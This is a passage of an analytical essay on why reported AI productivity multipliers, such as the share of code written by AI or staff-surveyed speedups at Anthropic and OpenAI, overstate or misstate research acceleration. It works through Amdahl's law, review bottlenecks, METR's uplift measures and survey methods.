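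Even if every task were rated correctly, the index wouldn't measure the hours saved. "Leads" means that AI completes most of a task while a person supervises, and supervising can take minutes or days. If Claude makes a chart from one request and the person spends 10 minutes on it instead of the 3 hours it would take by hand, the speedup is 18x. The ten-hour feature might also count as AL4, but its speedup is 2.2x. A task at AL3 can save more time than one at AL4. For example, a person who works closely with Claude and finishes a 40-hour job in 8 hours has a speedup of 5x.

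Suppose, generously, that the index weights tasks by the hours they would take without AI, and that 26% of those hours are at AL4, 65% at AL3 and 9% below AL3. If people still spend half of the original time on AL4 tasks, 90% on AL3 tasks and all of it on the rest, they need 80.5% of their old hours, a speedup of 1.2x. If they spend a tenth on AL4 tasks, a third on AL3 tasks and all of it on the rest, they need about 33% of their old hours, a speedup of 3x. Both cases fit the definitions of the levels and give the same published index.

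The index is better suited to showing change than speed. If the judge was equally generous about both months, a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months would be hard to explain by generous rating alone. But that rise doesn't convert into a change in research speed. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and that period includes February, when Claude led almost none of the work. Either most of the speedup came after February, or AI was already speeding up research considerably at AL3 and below.

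### OpenAI's automated research intern

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI said that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of having an "automated research intern" by that month, which it had announced the previous autumn. It means a system that can complete "well-defined" research tasks under human direction, some of which would take a skilled researcher "a few days". People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

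Unlike an automation level, this definition includes a baseline, since "a few days" is a rough value for H, but it doesn't specify h. Suppose a task would take a researcher three 8-hour days, or 24 hours. If she spends 4 hours defining the task and checking the result, the intern makes her 6 times as fast at it. If she spends 16 hours, the speedup is 1.5x, and the system still fits the definition. Much of the difference may come from the work of making the task "well-defined". Somebody has to turn a vague worry, such as a model doing oddly badly on long problems, into a task with a clear end, and that can take more thought than the experiment itself.

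OpenAI also published some evidence on how much direction its agents need. It used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at tasks that researchers gave them, and it grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would take. Over the last six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the 4-to-8-hour group involved at least one human intervention. The intervention rate rose with task complexity, so it may well be higher for the multi-day tasks in the definition of the intern.

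An intervention rate doesn't measure how much time people spend. A task's only intervention could be a one-line reply to the agent's question or an afternoon spent finding its mistake. A task with no interventions also takes a person's time, because someone has to understand the problem beforehand and check the answer afterwards. In the ten-hour task, the engineer spent 4.5 hours even though she never intervened while the agent ran.

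The rate also covers only tasks that succeeded, and failed attempts can take a lot of time. Suppose the agent fails at one feature in four and the engineer discovers this only when she checks. By then she has spent 4.5 hours on the feature. She needs another hour of reading and 6 hours to design, write and test it herself, which brings the total to 11.5 hours. Her average over the four features is 6.25 hours, which lowers her speedup from 2.2x to 1.6x. OpenAI's success rates generally rose for tasks of several lengths from January to July, so the time lost to failures has probably been shrinking. Its figures leave out tasks whose outcome the classifier couldn't determine, and those may include some where a researcher gave up on the agent and finished the work by hand.

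## Why does a 90% share not mean ten times the speed?

A 90% share means ten times the speed only if the work AI takes over used to take up 90% of the time spent on the whole job, and people now spend no time on it. A 90% share of code rarely meets either condition.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl argued that the parts of a program that must run one after another limit how much extra processors can speed it up. The formula that bears his name applies to any job made of several parts. Suppose a job takes T hours without AI. Let p be the fraction of those hours that goes to the part AI speeds up, and let s be the factor by which AI speeds up that part. The rest of the job still takes (1 − p)T hours, and the accelerated part now takes pT/s hours. The speedup S is the old time divided by the new time. T cancels out, which leaves:

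S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI makes 90% of a job ten times as fast, the overall speedup is 1 / (0.1 + 0.09), or 5.3x. As AI gets faster at that 90%, the 0.09 shrinks towards zero and the overall speedup approaches 10x. In general, the upper limit is 1 / (1 − p), where p is the share of the job that AI speeds up. The shortcut formula is this limit with a company's reported share used as p.

But p is a share of the time a job took before AI, and companies mostly report shares of output. Suppose a team fixes 100 bugs a week. Ninety are easy and take 10 minutes each, and ten are hard and take 3 hours each, so the team spends 15 hours on the easy bugs and 30 on the hard ones. If AI fixes all the easy bugs, its share of the fixes is 90%, but p is only a third and the speedup is at most 1.5x. If AI fixes only the hard ones, its share is 10% and the speedup could reach 3x. *The Last Human Gate*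 (2026), a paper on automating governance tasks, similarly notes that one can't tell from AI's success rate on routine cases whether the remaining cases take more work than average.

### A 40-hour week

Suppose an engineer works 40 hours a week and spends 10 of them writing code. She spends the other 30 reading, debugging, planning, reviewing colleagues' work and attending meetings. AI now writes 90% of her code, and those lines used to take her 9 hours. Her speedup depends on how long she spends instructing the AI and checking its code.

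| Instructing and checking | Hours for the same week's work | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 1.29x |
| 4 hours | 35 | 1.14x |
| 10 hours | 41 | 0.98x |

In Amdahl's law, p is the share of the original time taken by the part being sped up, and s is that part's speedup. Here p is 22.5% (9 of 40 hours) in all three rows, and only s changes. It is infinite in the top row and 2.25 in the middle row, where 4 hours of instructing and checking replace 9 hours of typing. In the bottom row s is 0.9, so AI has made the engineer slower. She breaks even when instructing and checking take 9 hours.

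Even if AI wrote all of her code and she never had to look at it, she would still need 30 hours, a speedup of 1.33x. To make her ten times as fast, AI would have to save her 36 hours a week, and at least 26 of those would have to come from work other than writing code.

A 90% share can also come with no speedup. If the engineer still writes as much code by hand as before and AI adds nine worthless lines for each of hers, AI writes 90% of the code. She still needs 40 hours to do the same useful work, or longer if she reads the added lines.

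AI can also speed her up without writing any code. If she spends 10 hours a week on debugging and AI halves that by pointing her to the faulty lines, her week's work takes 35 hours. That is a speedup of 1.14x with a 0% share of the code, the same as she got from a 90% share with 4 hours of checking. *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* lists other help of this kind, such as pinpointing anomalies in data and monitoring experiments. It argues that AI models can shorten a researcher's feedback loops long before they can do research alone.

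### Bottlenecks in a team

The engineer does her tasks one after another, so any hour AI saves her is useful. In a team where different people do different steps, the slowest step limits the team's speed, so saving time on another step may not make the team any faster.

A hypothetical team has six programmers, three reviewers and one tester, who each work 40 hours a week. A change to the software takes 12 hours to write, 4 to review and 1 to test. The programmers can therefore write 20 changes a week, the reviewers can review 30 and the tester can test 40, so the team finishes 20.

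AI then makes writing four times as fast. The programmers can now write 80 changes a week, but the reviewers still get through only 30, so the team is 1.5 times as fast and unreviewed changes pile up. If AI also doubles the reviewers' speed, they can review 60 changes a week, but the tester can test only 40. The team is now twice as fast as it was without AI, although its programmers could truthfully report writing code four times as fast.

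Anthropic has run into this problem. In March, *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reported that code per engineer had grown 200% over the previous year and that review had become a bottleneck. It said customers were describing the same problem, with many pull requests skimmed instead of read carefully. Anthropic had a reason to stress the problem, because it was announcing an AI reviewer that it sells. But its June essay also describes the review constraint, calling it a signature of Amdahl's law, and adds that employees now come up with far more ideas, tools and initiatives than the company can pursue. Faster review would not remove that second bottleneck.

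### A company that tried to double its output

The most detailed study of the review bottleneck, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months.

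The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. By then the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored, a share that the shortcut formula would convert into a 10x speedup.

Even the 2.09x probably overstates AI's effect, because other things changed at the company over the same months. To isolate that effect, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, relative to developers whose AI use didn't change in the same months. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, then kept growing as they used it more. Their preferred estimate is a 1.46x gain at the level of use in April 2026. The size of the gain is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. Averaging over each developer's whole time with AI gives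 a gain between about 1.14x and 1.42x, depending on the method.

The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so these numbers could be too low as a measure of work done. But the study could not measure what the extra code was worth, so they could also be too high. The company was close to a best case, with no limits on what its developers could spend on AI tools, so He and colleagues consider their estimates an upper bound for the industry.

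The number of pull requests across the company grew 3.1x while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5x, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share covered by AI reviewers rose from about 19% to 84%. AI-authored pull requests took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to merging than other pull requests of similar size by the same author.

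So the company got past the bottleneck mostly by merging more code without a person reading it. This hadn't caused an obvious drop in quality by April 2026. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes stayed about the same, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature soon after merging AI-authored code. Neither measure would detect defects that nobody had noticed yet, or code that will be hard to change in two years. If there are many such problems, developers will have to spend some of the time they saved on repairs.

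### From lines of code to finished software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured how much of a gain in coding remains at the end of the process. Using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers, they matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one who hadn't. They took the second developer's output from a year earlier, when secret use of AI was less likely. The table gives the estimated increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A release is a version of the software that a developer packages for others to use.

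| Output | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside the developer | Agents working alone | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% | about 1,630% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 148% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | no estimate | 30% |

Developers with all three kinds of tool would therefore write about 17 times as many lines and make 2.8 times as many commits, but publish only 1.3 times as many releases. The commit and release figures aren't quite comparable, because the release figure excludes agents that work alone. Leaving those agents out of the commit figure too lowers it to about 2.5 times (a 145% rise), which is still a much larger increase than for releases.

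The 30% figure has other limitations. It comes from the minority of developers who were already publishing releases before they adopted AI. The data cover only public projects, and the developers adopted their agents in 2025, when models were weaker. A release is also a poor stand-in for a research result, since much of the code in AI research never goes into a product.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the human work at the later steps. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the code that arrives at a step and the human effort applied there. This elasticity measures how easily more of one input can make up for less of the other. At zero, a step needs both in fixed proportions, so extra code is useless without extra reviewing. With the fitted values, even an unlimited supply of code would raise the next step's output by only about 1.6x if human effort there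 stayed the same. They fitted a very simplified model to the autocomplete results alone, and they call the result suggestive.

Another bottleneck may come after release. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before the spring of 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026, but the total number of ratings each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat. Either the additional apps aren't very good, or users don't have the time to find and try them.

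### Moving people to the remaining work

Companies can move staff to the tasks that AI hasn't automated. If the six programmers in the invented team also learn to review and test, a change takes 3 hours to write with AI, 4 to review and 1 to test. The team has 400 hours a week, so it can finish 50 changes instead of 30. In *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects the economy, the bottleneck is also weaker the faster workers move from automated tasks to the others.

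This is a good reason to doubt that the team will stay at 1.5x, but it doesn't make the shortcut formula correct, because Amdahl's law already assumes that people use the time they save. The engineer with the 31-hour week is 1.29 times as fast only if she spends the 9 hours she saves on the next piece of work. Moving people also doesn't shorten review and testing, which still take 5 hours per change, so the team could never finish more than 80 changes a week, or 4x, even if writing took no time.

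The speedup may be smaller in practice, because reviewers need to know the code they are judging, and a programmer from another project can take weeks to learn it. The company that He and colleagues studied got more of its developers to review code, but not nearly enough to keep up with the amount produced.

Anthropic's essay makes a bolder version of the argument. Anthropic expects large gains even if Claude never becomes good at choosing research directions, because people could spend most of their time setting directions, a "single-digit fraction" of the work, while Claude does the rest. The argument works if that fraction is a share of researchers' time before AI. If setting directions took 5% of that time, the limit on the speedup is 20x. If it took 30%, because good researchers think for a long time before they run anything, the limit is 3.3x. The share of merged code written by AI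 doesn't show which percentage is closer.

### Changing how the work is done

Amdahl's law also assumes that the amount of work AI hasn't sped up stays the same for each result. Companies can sometimes reduce that work. For example, a team that used to hold long meetings to choose between three designs could have AI build all three and keep the one that works best.

How much this helps depends on how well additional code can replace other work. For a researcher whose coding took up half her time and became eight times as fast, Kwa estimates a speedup of 2.8x, which assumes that extra code can replace a good deal of other work. Amdahl's law assumes that it can replace none, and gives 1.8x. An elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which Demirer and colleagues estimated for software, gives about 2x. Nobody has measured this elasticity for AI research, where an easily run experiment may replace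 more thinking than extra code does in software.

A team at OpenAI reorganised its work around AI about as far as anyone has described in public. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how the team built an internal product from August 2025, with AI writing every line. Three engineers, later seven, merged about 1,500 pull requests in five months. Human checking became the bottleneck, so the team let its agents run the app, read its logs and record videos of bugs. The agents also took over almost all code review, and the engineers could look at a change before it was merged but didn't have to.

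The team estimates that writing the code by hand would have taken about ten times as long. That would be a real 10x speedup, but AI's share was 100% rather than 90%, and no second team built the same product by hand for comparison. Conditions were also unusually good, because the team started with an empty codebase that it could arrange to suit the agents, and a bug in an internal test version does little harm. Even so, the engineers for a time spent every Friday cleaning up poor AI code, until they had agents do this too. Lopopolo warns against assuming that others could do the same without a similar investment, and doesn't know how well such a codebase will stay coherent over several years.

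Older software seems to benefit much less. At the company with the doubling target, starting to use AI raised a developer's pull requests by 44% in codebases created since 2022. The increase in older codebases was 12%, too small to distinguish from chance. Reorganisation therefore weakens the argument from Amdahl's law most for new projects where mistakes do little harm. A short research experiment may fit that description better than the software for a months-long training run.

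*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) argues that the gains from AI depend on the order of tasks in a workflow as well as on how many of them AI can do. Suppose AI can do the first and third steps of a job but a person has to do the second. She has to check the first result, do her own step and hand the work back with new instructions. Once AI can also do the second step, she only has to check the end result. A small improvement in AI can therefore save a lot of human time at once, after a long period in which better models made little difference.

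### When AI takes over the bottleneck

Anthropic responded to its shortage of reviewers by having AI review code too. Its tool runs several agents that look for bugs in each pull request and check each other's findings. The share of pull requests that received substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company adopted the tool, and engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect. The tool eases the load on reviewers, but a person still has to approve each pull request.

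To replace human reviewers, an AI reviewer would have to be reliable enough for people to stop reading the code. Anthropic estimated that automated review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. Catching that many is impressive, since the company's engineers had missed all of them. But AI would still have missed the other two thirds, and the estimate doesn't cover bugs that human reviewers catch but AI would miss.

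The GitHub data also suggest that AI is moving into later steps. Demirer and colleagues used the model they had fitted to autocomplete, which only helps with typing code, to predict the effects of agents that work alongside a developer. The predictions for files, commits and pull requests were about two thirds too low, probably because these agents do some of the later work themselves. The researchers expect that the gap between code and releases may narrow as AI takes over more of that work.

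This is the strongest reply to the argument from Amdahl's law, because p itself would rise. It weakens the argument only where people actually stop repeating the AI's work. The gains then grow quickly as less human work remains. If AI cuts the engineer's 40-hour week to 10 hours, she is 4 times as fast. If it saves her another 6 hours, leaving 4, she is 10 times as fast. AI would then be doing 90% of her work, measured in her former hours, and the shortcut formula would give her correct speedup, as long as she didn't have to wait for chips to run her experiments.

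## Why does the multiplier depend on which tasks are compared?

Amdahl's law compares how long the same work takes with and without AI. But people change what they work on when some of it becomes much faster. A company can then calculate the multiplier from the tasks its staff did before AI or from the tasks they do now. Using the current tasks usually gives a higher multiplier, and neither multiplier measures how much more the staff achieve.

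In May 2026, METR defined three multipliers to keep these comparisons apart. *Uplift on old tasks* takes the tasks a person would do on a typical day before AI was available, and divides the time they take without AI by the time they take with it. *Uplift on new tasks* is the same ratio for the tasks she chooses on a typical day now that she has AI, including those she still does by hand. *Value uplift* is the factor by which the worth of her output rises when she is free to choose her tasks in both cases. Under some simplifying assumptions, the three always come in the same order:

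uplift on old tasks ≤ value uplift ≤ uplift on new tasks

### Documents and pull requests

In METR's example, a software engineer spends an 8-hour day writing documents and pull requests. AI doubles her speed at pull requests and doesn't help with documents. She spends half her day on each, both before and after she gets AI.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hours per document | 1 | 1 |
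| Hours per pull request | 1 | 0.5 |
| Documents per day | 4 | 4 |
| Pull requests per day | 4 | 8 |

Her old tasks, 4 documents and 4 pull requests, take 8 hours without AI and 6 with it, an uplift of 33%. Her new tasks, 4 documents and 8 pull requests, would take 12 hours without AI and 8 with it, an uplift of 50%. The value uplift depends on what the two kinds of work are worth. If value is the square root of documents times pull requests, her output's value rises from √(4 × 4) = 4 to √(4 × 8) = 5.66, an uplift of 41%.

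These figures are close because AI only slightly changed how long one task takes relative to the other. METR's second case uses the same formula for value, but a pull request takes 5 hours without AI and 1 hour with it. The engineer writes 4 documents and 0.8 of a pull request per day without AI, and 4 of each with it.

| | Pull requests 2x faster | Pull requests 5x faster |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift on old tasks | +33% | +67% |
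| Value uplift | +41% | +124% |
| Uplift on new tasks | +50% | +200% |

In the second case, the engineer could truthfully report a multiplier of 1.7x, 2.2x or 3x. The shortcut formula can give 3x even if her company avoids the problems of counting lines by measuring AI's share in hours of human work. Her new tasks would take 24 hours by hand and AI saves 16 of those hours, so AI's share is 67% and the formula gives 3x.

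Greenblatt's "current work acceleration" is the uplift on new tasks for a whole company. A commenter on Redwood Research's post called both this measure and the share of work done by AI "relatively useless" because they don't account for how AI changes the work a company does. That seems too harsh for current work acceleration, which is still an upper limit on the value uplift if METR's assumptions hold.

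Serial labour acceleration is closer to the value uplift. In METR's first case, if the engineer worked without AI but did everything 1.41 times as fast, she would write 5.66 documents and 5.66 pull requests per day. By the square-root formula, that is worth as much as the 4 documents and 8 pull requests she writes with AI, so her serial labour acceleration is also 1.41x.

### Why value lies in between

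With AI, the engineer in the first case could finish her old tasks in 6 hours. If she spent the other 2 hours on more of the same mix, she would write 5.33 documents and 5.33 pull requests, a third more of each. If a third more of everything is worth a third more, her value uplift would be 33%. She chose 4 documents and 8 pull requests instead. If she always picks the most valuable day's work she can do, her choice is worth at least as much as the old mix would have been, so the value uplift can't be lower than the uplift on old tasks.

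The upper limit comes from what she chose before she had AI. Without AI, her new tasks would have taken 12 hours, so in 8 hours she could have done two thirds of them, or 2.67 documents and 5.33 pull requests, worth two thirds of what she produces now. She chose to write 4 of each instead, which must have been worth at least as much. Her present output is therefore worth at most 1.5 times her old output, so the value uplift can't be higher than the uplift on new tasks.

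METR traces these inequalities to the economist A. A. Konüs's 1924 work on the cost of living. Konüs studied how much better off people are when some prices fall. Suppose the price of chicken halves and the price of beef stays the same. Last year's groceries now cost less, but that saving understates the benefit because shoppers can save even more by switching from beef to chicken. This year's groceries contain more chicken, so the difference between their cost at the old and new prices overstates the benefit. In METR's version, the hours a task takes are its price, and the working day is the shopper's budget.

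*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) proves the result for any number of tasks. It also covers cases where one can rank two days' work by value but can't put a number on either. In those cases, the value uplift is the time a person would need without AI to produce equally valuable work, divided by the time she needs with AI. Without AI, the engineer would match the value of her current output by writing 5.66 documents and 5.66 pull requests, which would take 11.3 hours instead of 8. This again gives 1.41x. The 11.3 hours is less than the 12 she would need to do her actual tasks without AI, because she would choose a different mix.

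The proof assumes that people have a fixed amount of time, know how much AI helps with each task, and choose their tasks to produce the most value. It also assumes that doing twice as much of everything is worth twice as much, which may not hold at a company. If nobody needs more than 4 documents and 4 pull requests per day, the engineer still has a 33% uplift on old tasks and can finish early, but her output is worth no more than before.

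### Cadillac tasks

Uplift on new tasks overstates value most when people take up work they would never have done without AI. METR calls a task a *Cadillac task* if someone does it only because AI has made it quick and it adds much less value than the time ratio suggests.

*LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (Cunningham, 2026) compares AI's effect to making a Cadillac cost the same as a Toyota, rather than lowering the price of all cars. A Toyota driver who can now get a Cadillac for the same money is better off, but by less than the old difference in price, because she would already have bought a Cadillac if it had been worth that much more to her.

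Suppose a researcher could make five charts for a paper, and they are worth 6, 4, 3, 2 and 1.5 hours of her other work. Each chart takes 5 hours by hand, so she makes only the first. With AI, each takes 1 hour, so she makes all five. AI saves 4 hours on the chart she used to make, and it appears to save 20 hours on the charts she makes now. She actually gains 10.5 hours, because she saves 4 hours on the first chart and gains 3, 2, 1 and 0.5 hours from the others, after subtracting the hour each takes. AI appears to save 4 hours on the fifth chart, a clear Cadillac task, but she gains only half an hour from it.

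*Formal Uplift* describes how one of its authors began building personal apps with Claude Code once a new model could produce a working app at the first attempt. Each app took minutes, when it would previously have taken him months. But he had built almost none before, even with earlier AI tools, which suggests that the apps hadn't been worth the effort to him. The note suggests that such tasks may partly explain why workers report feeling 2 to 10 times as productive while productivity growth across the economy remains modest.

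A small amount of time on Cadillac tasks can change a multiplier a lot. Cunningham imagines spending 5 minutes per day using ChatGPT for literature reviews that would take him 8 hours by hand, a speedup of roughly 100x. If AI helps with nothing else, he now does about 16 hours' worth of tasks in an 8-hour day. The literature reviews take up 1% of his day but raise his uplift on new tasks to 2x. He guesses that his real productivity gain from AI is much lower than 2x.

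The time saving was far larger for the 800 fixes that Claude made at Anthropic. The engineer in charge thought they would have taken a person four years. Fixing other people's bugs is slow, and people struggle to keep so much unfamiliar context in their heads. Anthropic presents the fixes as work that wouldn't have happened otherwise.

Anthropic doesn't say how long the engineer spent supervising. Suppose it was two weeks, and a year has 50 working weeks. The fixes would have taken 200 weeks by hand, so the time ratio is 100x. If AI makes her 1.5 times as fast during the other 48 weeks, those weeks' tasks would take 72 weeks by hand. The year's work would then take 272 weeks by hand instead of 50, so this one project raises her uplift on new tasks for the year from 1.5x to 5.4x.

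The value uplift could be almost anywhere between those two figures. The fixes were presumably worth at least as much as whatever else the engineer could have done in the two weeks. If they were worth only that much, her value uplift for the year is still about 1.5x. It would approach 5.4x only if the fixes were worth nearly four years of an engineer's ordinary work. The thousandfold drop in errors doesn't show how much the fixes were worth, because it could be from a million errors a day to a thousand, or from a thousand a year to one. Anthropic hasn't published the number of errors or what they cost its customers.

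Kwa uses similar reasoning to set a minimum value for the "barely useful" code that his colleagues at METR now produce, such as a web interface for watching agents at work, or code that redoes a project's whole statistical method for one sanity check. Most of his colleagues are less than 25 times as fast at such code with AI, so a task that would take 25 hours by hand takes them more than an hour. If they choose their tasks sensibly, that task should be worth at least an hour of their normal coding. By this argument, the extra code is worth at least 4% as much as normal code that would take equally long to write by hand.

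Some new tasks may also be worth far more than anyone expected. A researcher at Anthropic who ran many copies of Claude on different approaches to one problem compared doing so to having a million horses instead of a faster car. If researchers are bad at predicting which ideas will work, their having skipped an experiment in the past is only weak evidence that it had little value. An occasional success among the experiments that take little effort could be worth more than the researcher's usual work, and uplift measured on old tasks would not include it.

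### Anthropic's 2025 staff survey

Anthropic (2025) asked 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 how they used Claude, and interviewed 53 of them. They reported using it in about 60% of their work and being 50% more productive as a result. They reported that a year earlier they had used it in 28% of their work and been 20% more productive.

The shortcut formula would turn a 60% share into a 2.5x multiplier, well above the 1.5x that staff reported. For the year before, it gives 1.4x, while staff reported 1.2x. One reason for the gap is that staff can use Claude in a piece of work without having it do all of that work. More than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of their work.

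The speedup on the assisted work depends on whether the 60% is measured before or after people start using Claude. If the work took 60% of their time before, Claude must make it 2.25 times as fast for them to be 1.5 times as productive overall. If it takes 60% of their time now, Claude only needs to make it 1.83 times as fast.

Staff also estimated that 27% of the work Claude helped with would not have happened without it. This included interactive dashboards, documentation and tests, and exploratory work that would have taken too long by hand. Anthropic separately analysed records of Claude Code use and found that 8.6% of tasks were "papercut fixes", minor improvements that people say they would typically have put off.

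The 50% gain is hard to interpret because 27% of the work Claude helps with consists of extra tasks that nobody would have done otherwise. Suppose staff measured all their work by how long it would take by hand, and counted the extra tasks in their productivity. For every 100 hours' worth of work they used to finish, they now finish 150. Claude helps with 90 of those hours, and 24 of the 90 are extra. That leaves 126 hours of work that somebody would have done eventually. The gain is 1.5x if the extra tasks are worth as much per hour as the rest, and 1.26x if they are worth nothing.

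When staff rated their work by category, such as debugging, they reported spending slightly less time on most categories and producing considerably more. We would expect this if they used much of the saved time to do more of the same kind of work. But some reported spending significantly more time on tasks when they used Claude, because they had to clean up or understand its code, or because they kept working on problems they would previously have abandoned.

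Anthropic considers the 50% roughly consistent with the 67% rise in merged pull requests per engineer. The rise in pull requests is some evidence that output rose, but it can't show how much the value of that output rose, because a pull request may fix only a minor annoyance. Anthropic also warns that the answers weren't anonymous, that keen users of Claude may have been more likely to respond, and that the figures for the year before come from memory.

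Later surveys have tried to account for the extra tasks. In its March 2026 poll, the source of the 4x figure, Anthropic asked about output on the kinds of projects people would have worked on regardless. METR (2026) asked about value and speed separately.

### An estimate for the whole economy

Extra tasks are also a problem for a much broader estimate by Alex Tamkin and Peter McCrory, in Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations*. They had Claude read 100,000 conversations and estimate how long each task took with AI and how long it would take a professional without it. On average, AI cut the time by about 80%, a 5-fold speedup. They then matched the conversations to tasks in the O\*NET database to estimate the effect on the US economy.

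As METR summarises the calculation, people regularly use Claude for about 11% of the economy's tasks, weighted by wages. Tamkin and McCrory combined the share and the speedup with Hulten's theorem. It states that a small improvement in one activity raises total output in proportion to that activity's share of the economy. If work with an 11% share becomes 1% more productive, output rises by about 0.11%. A 5x speedup is like a long series of such small improvements. If the share stays at 11% throughout, they add up to:

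0.11 × ln 5 ≈ 0.18

METR gives the result as roughly 17%. Anthropic reported a gain of 1.8% per year because it assumed that the whole economy would take ten years to adopt AI.

The share can change, and the result depends heavily on whether it does. Cunningham calculated the gain in output from a 5x speedup on work that takes 10% of people's time, under different assumptions about how easily that work can replace other work.

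| Can the faster work replace other work? | Gain if the 10% is its share before AI | Gain if the 10% is its share now |
|---|---|---|
| No | 8.7% | 40% |
| Enough that its share of time stays the same | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| More easily (elasticity of substitution of 2) | 40% | 8.7% |

In the bottom row, people do much more of the work once it becomes fast. Work that takes 10% of their time now took only about 2% before, so speeding it up did little to speed up their old mix of tasks. In the top row, people keep doing the same mix of tasks, so work that takes 10% of their time now used to take more than a third. The same reported share can therefore imply a gain of 8.7% or 40%, and a company's figures for one month don't show which row applies.

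METR argues that Tamkin and McCrory's estimate is probably too high, even though they weighted tasks by how people spent their time before AI, which might be expected to make it too low. METR's reason is that each O\*NET task is a group of different tasks. For example, one covers preparing invoices, reports, memos, letters and financial statements. Claude may well be 5 times as fast at turning source material into a memo, but people can respond by writing more memos of the kind that Claude is good at. If the total time they spend on documents stays the same, a calculation that uses whole groups would miss this shift.

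Suppose an office assistant used to spend 10 hours a week on letters that AI can't help with. Now she spends 9 hours on letters and 1 hour using Claude to write summaries that would take 5 hours by hand. Every conversation she has with Claude shows a 5x speedup, but she has gained at most 40%, because the work she now does in 10 hours would take 14 without AI. If the summaries are worth only as much as the letters she gave up, she has gained nothing. METR concludes that if people switch enough of their work to tasks that AI speeds up, even an enormous speedup in the conversations can come with a tiny gain in value.

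Anthropic acknowledged that people probably bring Claude the tasks they expect it to be good at, and that the conversations don't show how long they spend checking its answers. In January 2026, Anthropic also accounted for how often Claude succeeds, which lowered the estimate from 1.8 to 1.2 percentage points a year for its chat app, and to 1.0 for businesses that connect their own software to Claude. But it still treated each O\*NET task as a single unit, so METR's objection applies to the lower figures too.

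### When the order can reverse

METR lists several reasons why the three uplifts might not come in the expected order. One is that people choose tasks based on how much they think AI helps, and they can be wrong. Suppose the engineer in the first case wrongly believes that AI speeds up writing documents, and starts writing 6 documents and 4 pull requests per day. These take 8 hours with AI and would take 10 without it, so her uplift on new tasks is 25%, below the 33% on her old tasks. By the square-root formula, her value uplift is 22%, lower than both.

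People may also choose tasks for their future benefit. An engineer who spends every Friday trying to get agents to do things they are still bad at will produce less this month, but she may be much faster next year. Some people may enjoy working with agents, and Kwa suspects that writing code with AI has become fun enough for people to do too much of it. METR adds that employers find it hard to give people incentives to be as productive as possible. An employee who builds a dashboard to impress her manager may help her own career without helping the company's research.

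There is no standard way to divide work into tasks. "Writing a report" can count as one task or as twenty that AI speeds up by different amounts. The tasks people did before AI are also becoming harder to identify at companies where staff have relied on AI for years or have never done their current job without it.

To measure how people's choices change, Cunningham suggests asking them which tasks they would do with and without AI, or adding a delay to each use of AI and seeing which tasks they drop. If the researcher with the five charts had to wait an extra hour for each one, she would stop making the fifth and see little point in the fourth. Her employer would learn that AI hadn't saved her 4 hours on each. But the test would only measure how valuable she thinks the charts are, and she could be wrong about their value too.

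## How far can reported multipliers be trusted?

AI companies mostly rely on their staff to estimate how long work would have taken without AI. The best-known result is Anthropic's 4x multiplier, from a March 2026 poll of 130 people on its research teams.

### Anthropic's 4x

Anthropic first published the figure of about 4x on 7 April in the system card for Mythos Preview, the report on the model's abilities and risks. It wrote that it had asked technical staff about their productivity uplift compared with having no AI, and that the figure was the geometric mean of widely varying answers. The card didn't include the wording of the question or the number of respondents.

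Greenblatt complained in Redwood Research's post that there was almost no public information about the survey. He wanted to know what Anthropic had asked and how long people had spent answering, and he thought the company should say so if the survey had been low-effort. Nine days after the first card, Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* (2026) described an informal Slack poll in which staff only had to give a quick estimate. Greenblatt edited the post to thank Anthropic for the details.

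Anthropic asked staff how much AI had sped up their output over the past week, compared with having no access to models. They could choose 1x, 1.25x, 1.5x, 2x, 3x, 5x, 10x or at least 20x. In the example given, 1.25x meant producing 25% more on core team projects that would have gone ahead with or without AI. Anyone who hadn't made meaningful use of Mythos Preview was supposed to skip the question. Answering was optional for everyone else, so the 130 who answered weren't a random sample.

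4x wasn't an answer option, but the geometric mean of the answers can still be 4x. Suppose ten people answer 1.5x, 2x, 2x, 3x, 3x, 5x, 5x, 5x, 10x and 20x. The geometric mean is the tenth root of the product of their answers, which is 4.1x. Their ordinary average is 5.7x, because the 20x answer raises it much more than it raises the geometric mean.

In June, Anthropic described the same result as a median of around 4x. The nearest options were 3x and 5x, so the median of the 130 answers is exactly 4x only if 65 people chose 3x or less and 65 chose 5x or more. Otherwise, the median has to be one of the options.

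The June essay added that the 4x applied to output "on the kinds of projects they would have been working on regardless", a condition the first card hadn't mentioned. The condition makes a large difference because staff should then leave out projects they took up only because of AI, which brings their answers closer to an uplift on old tasks.

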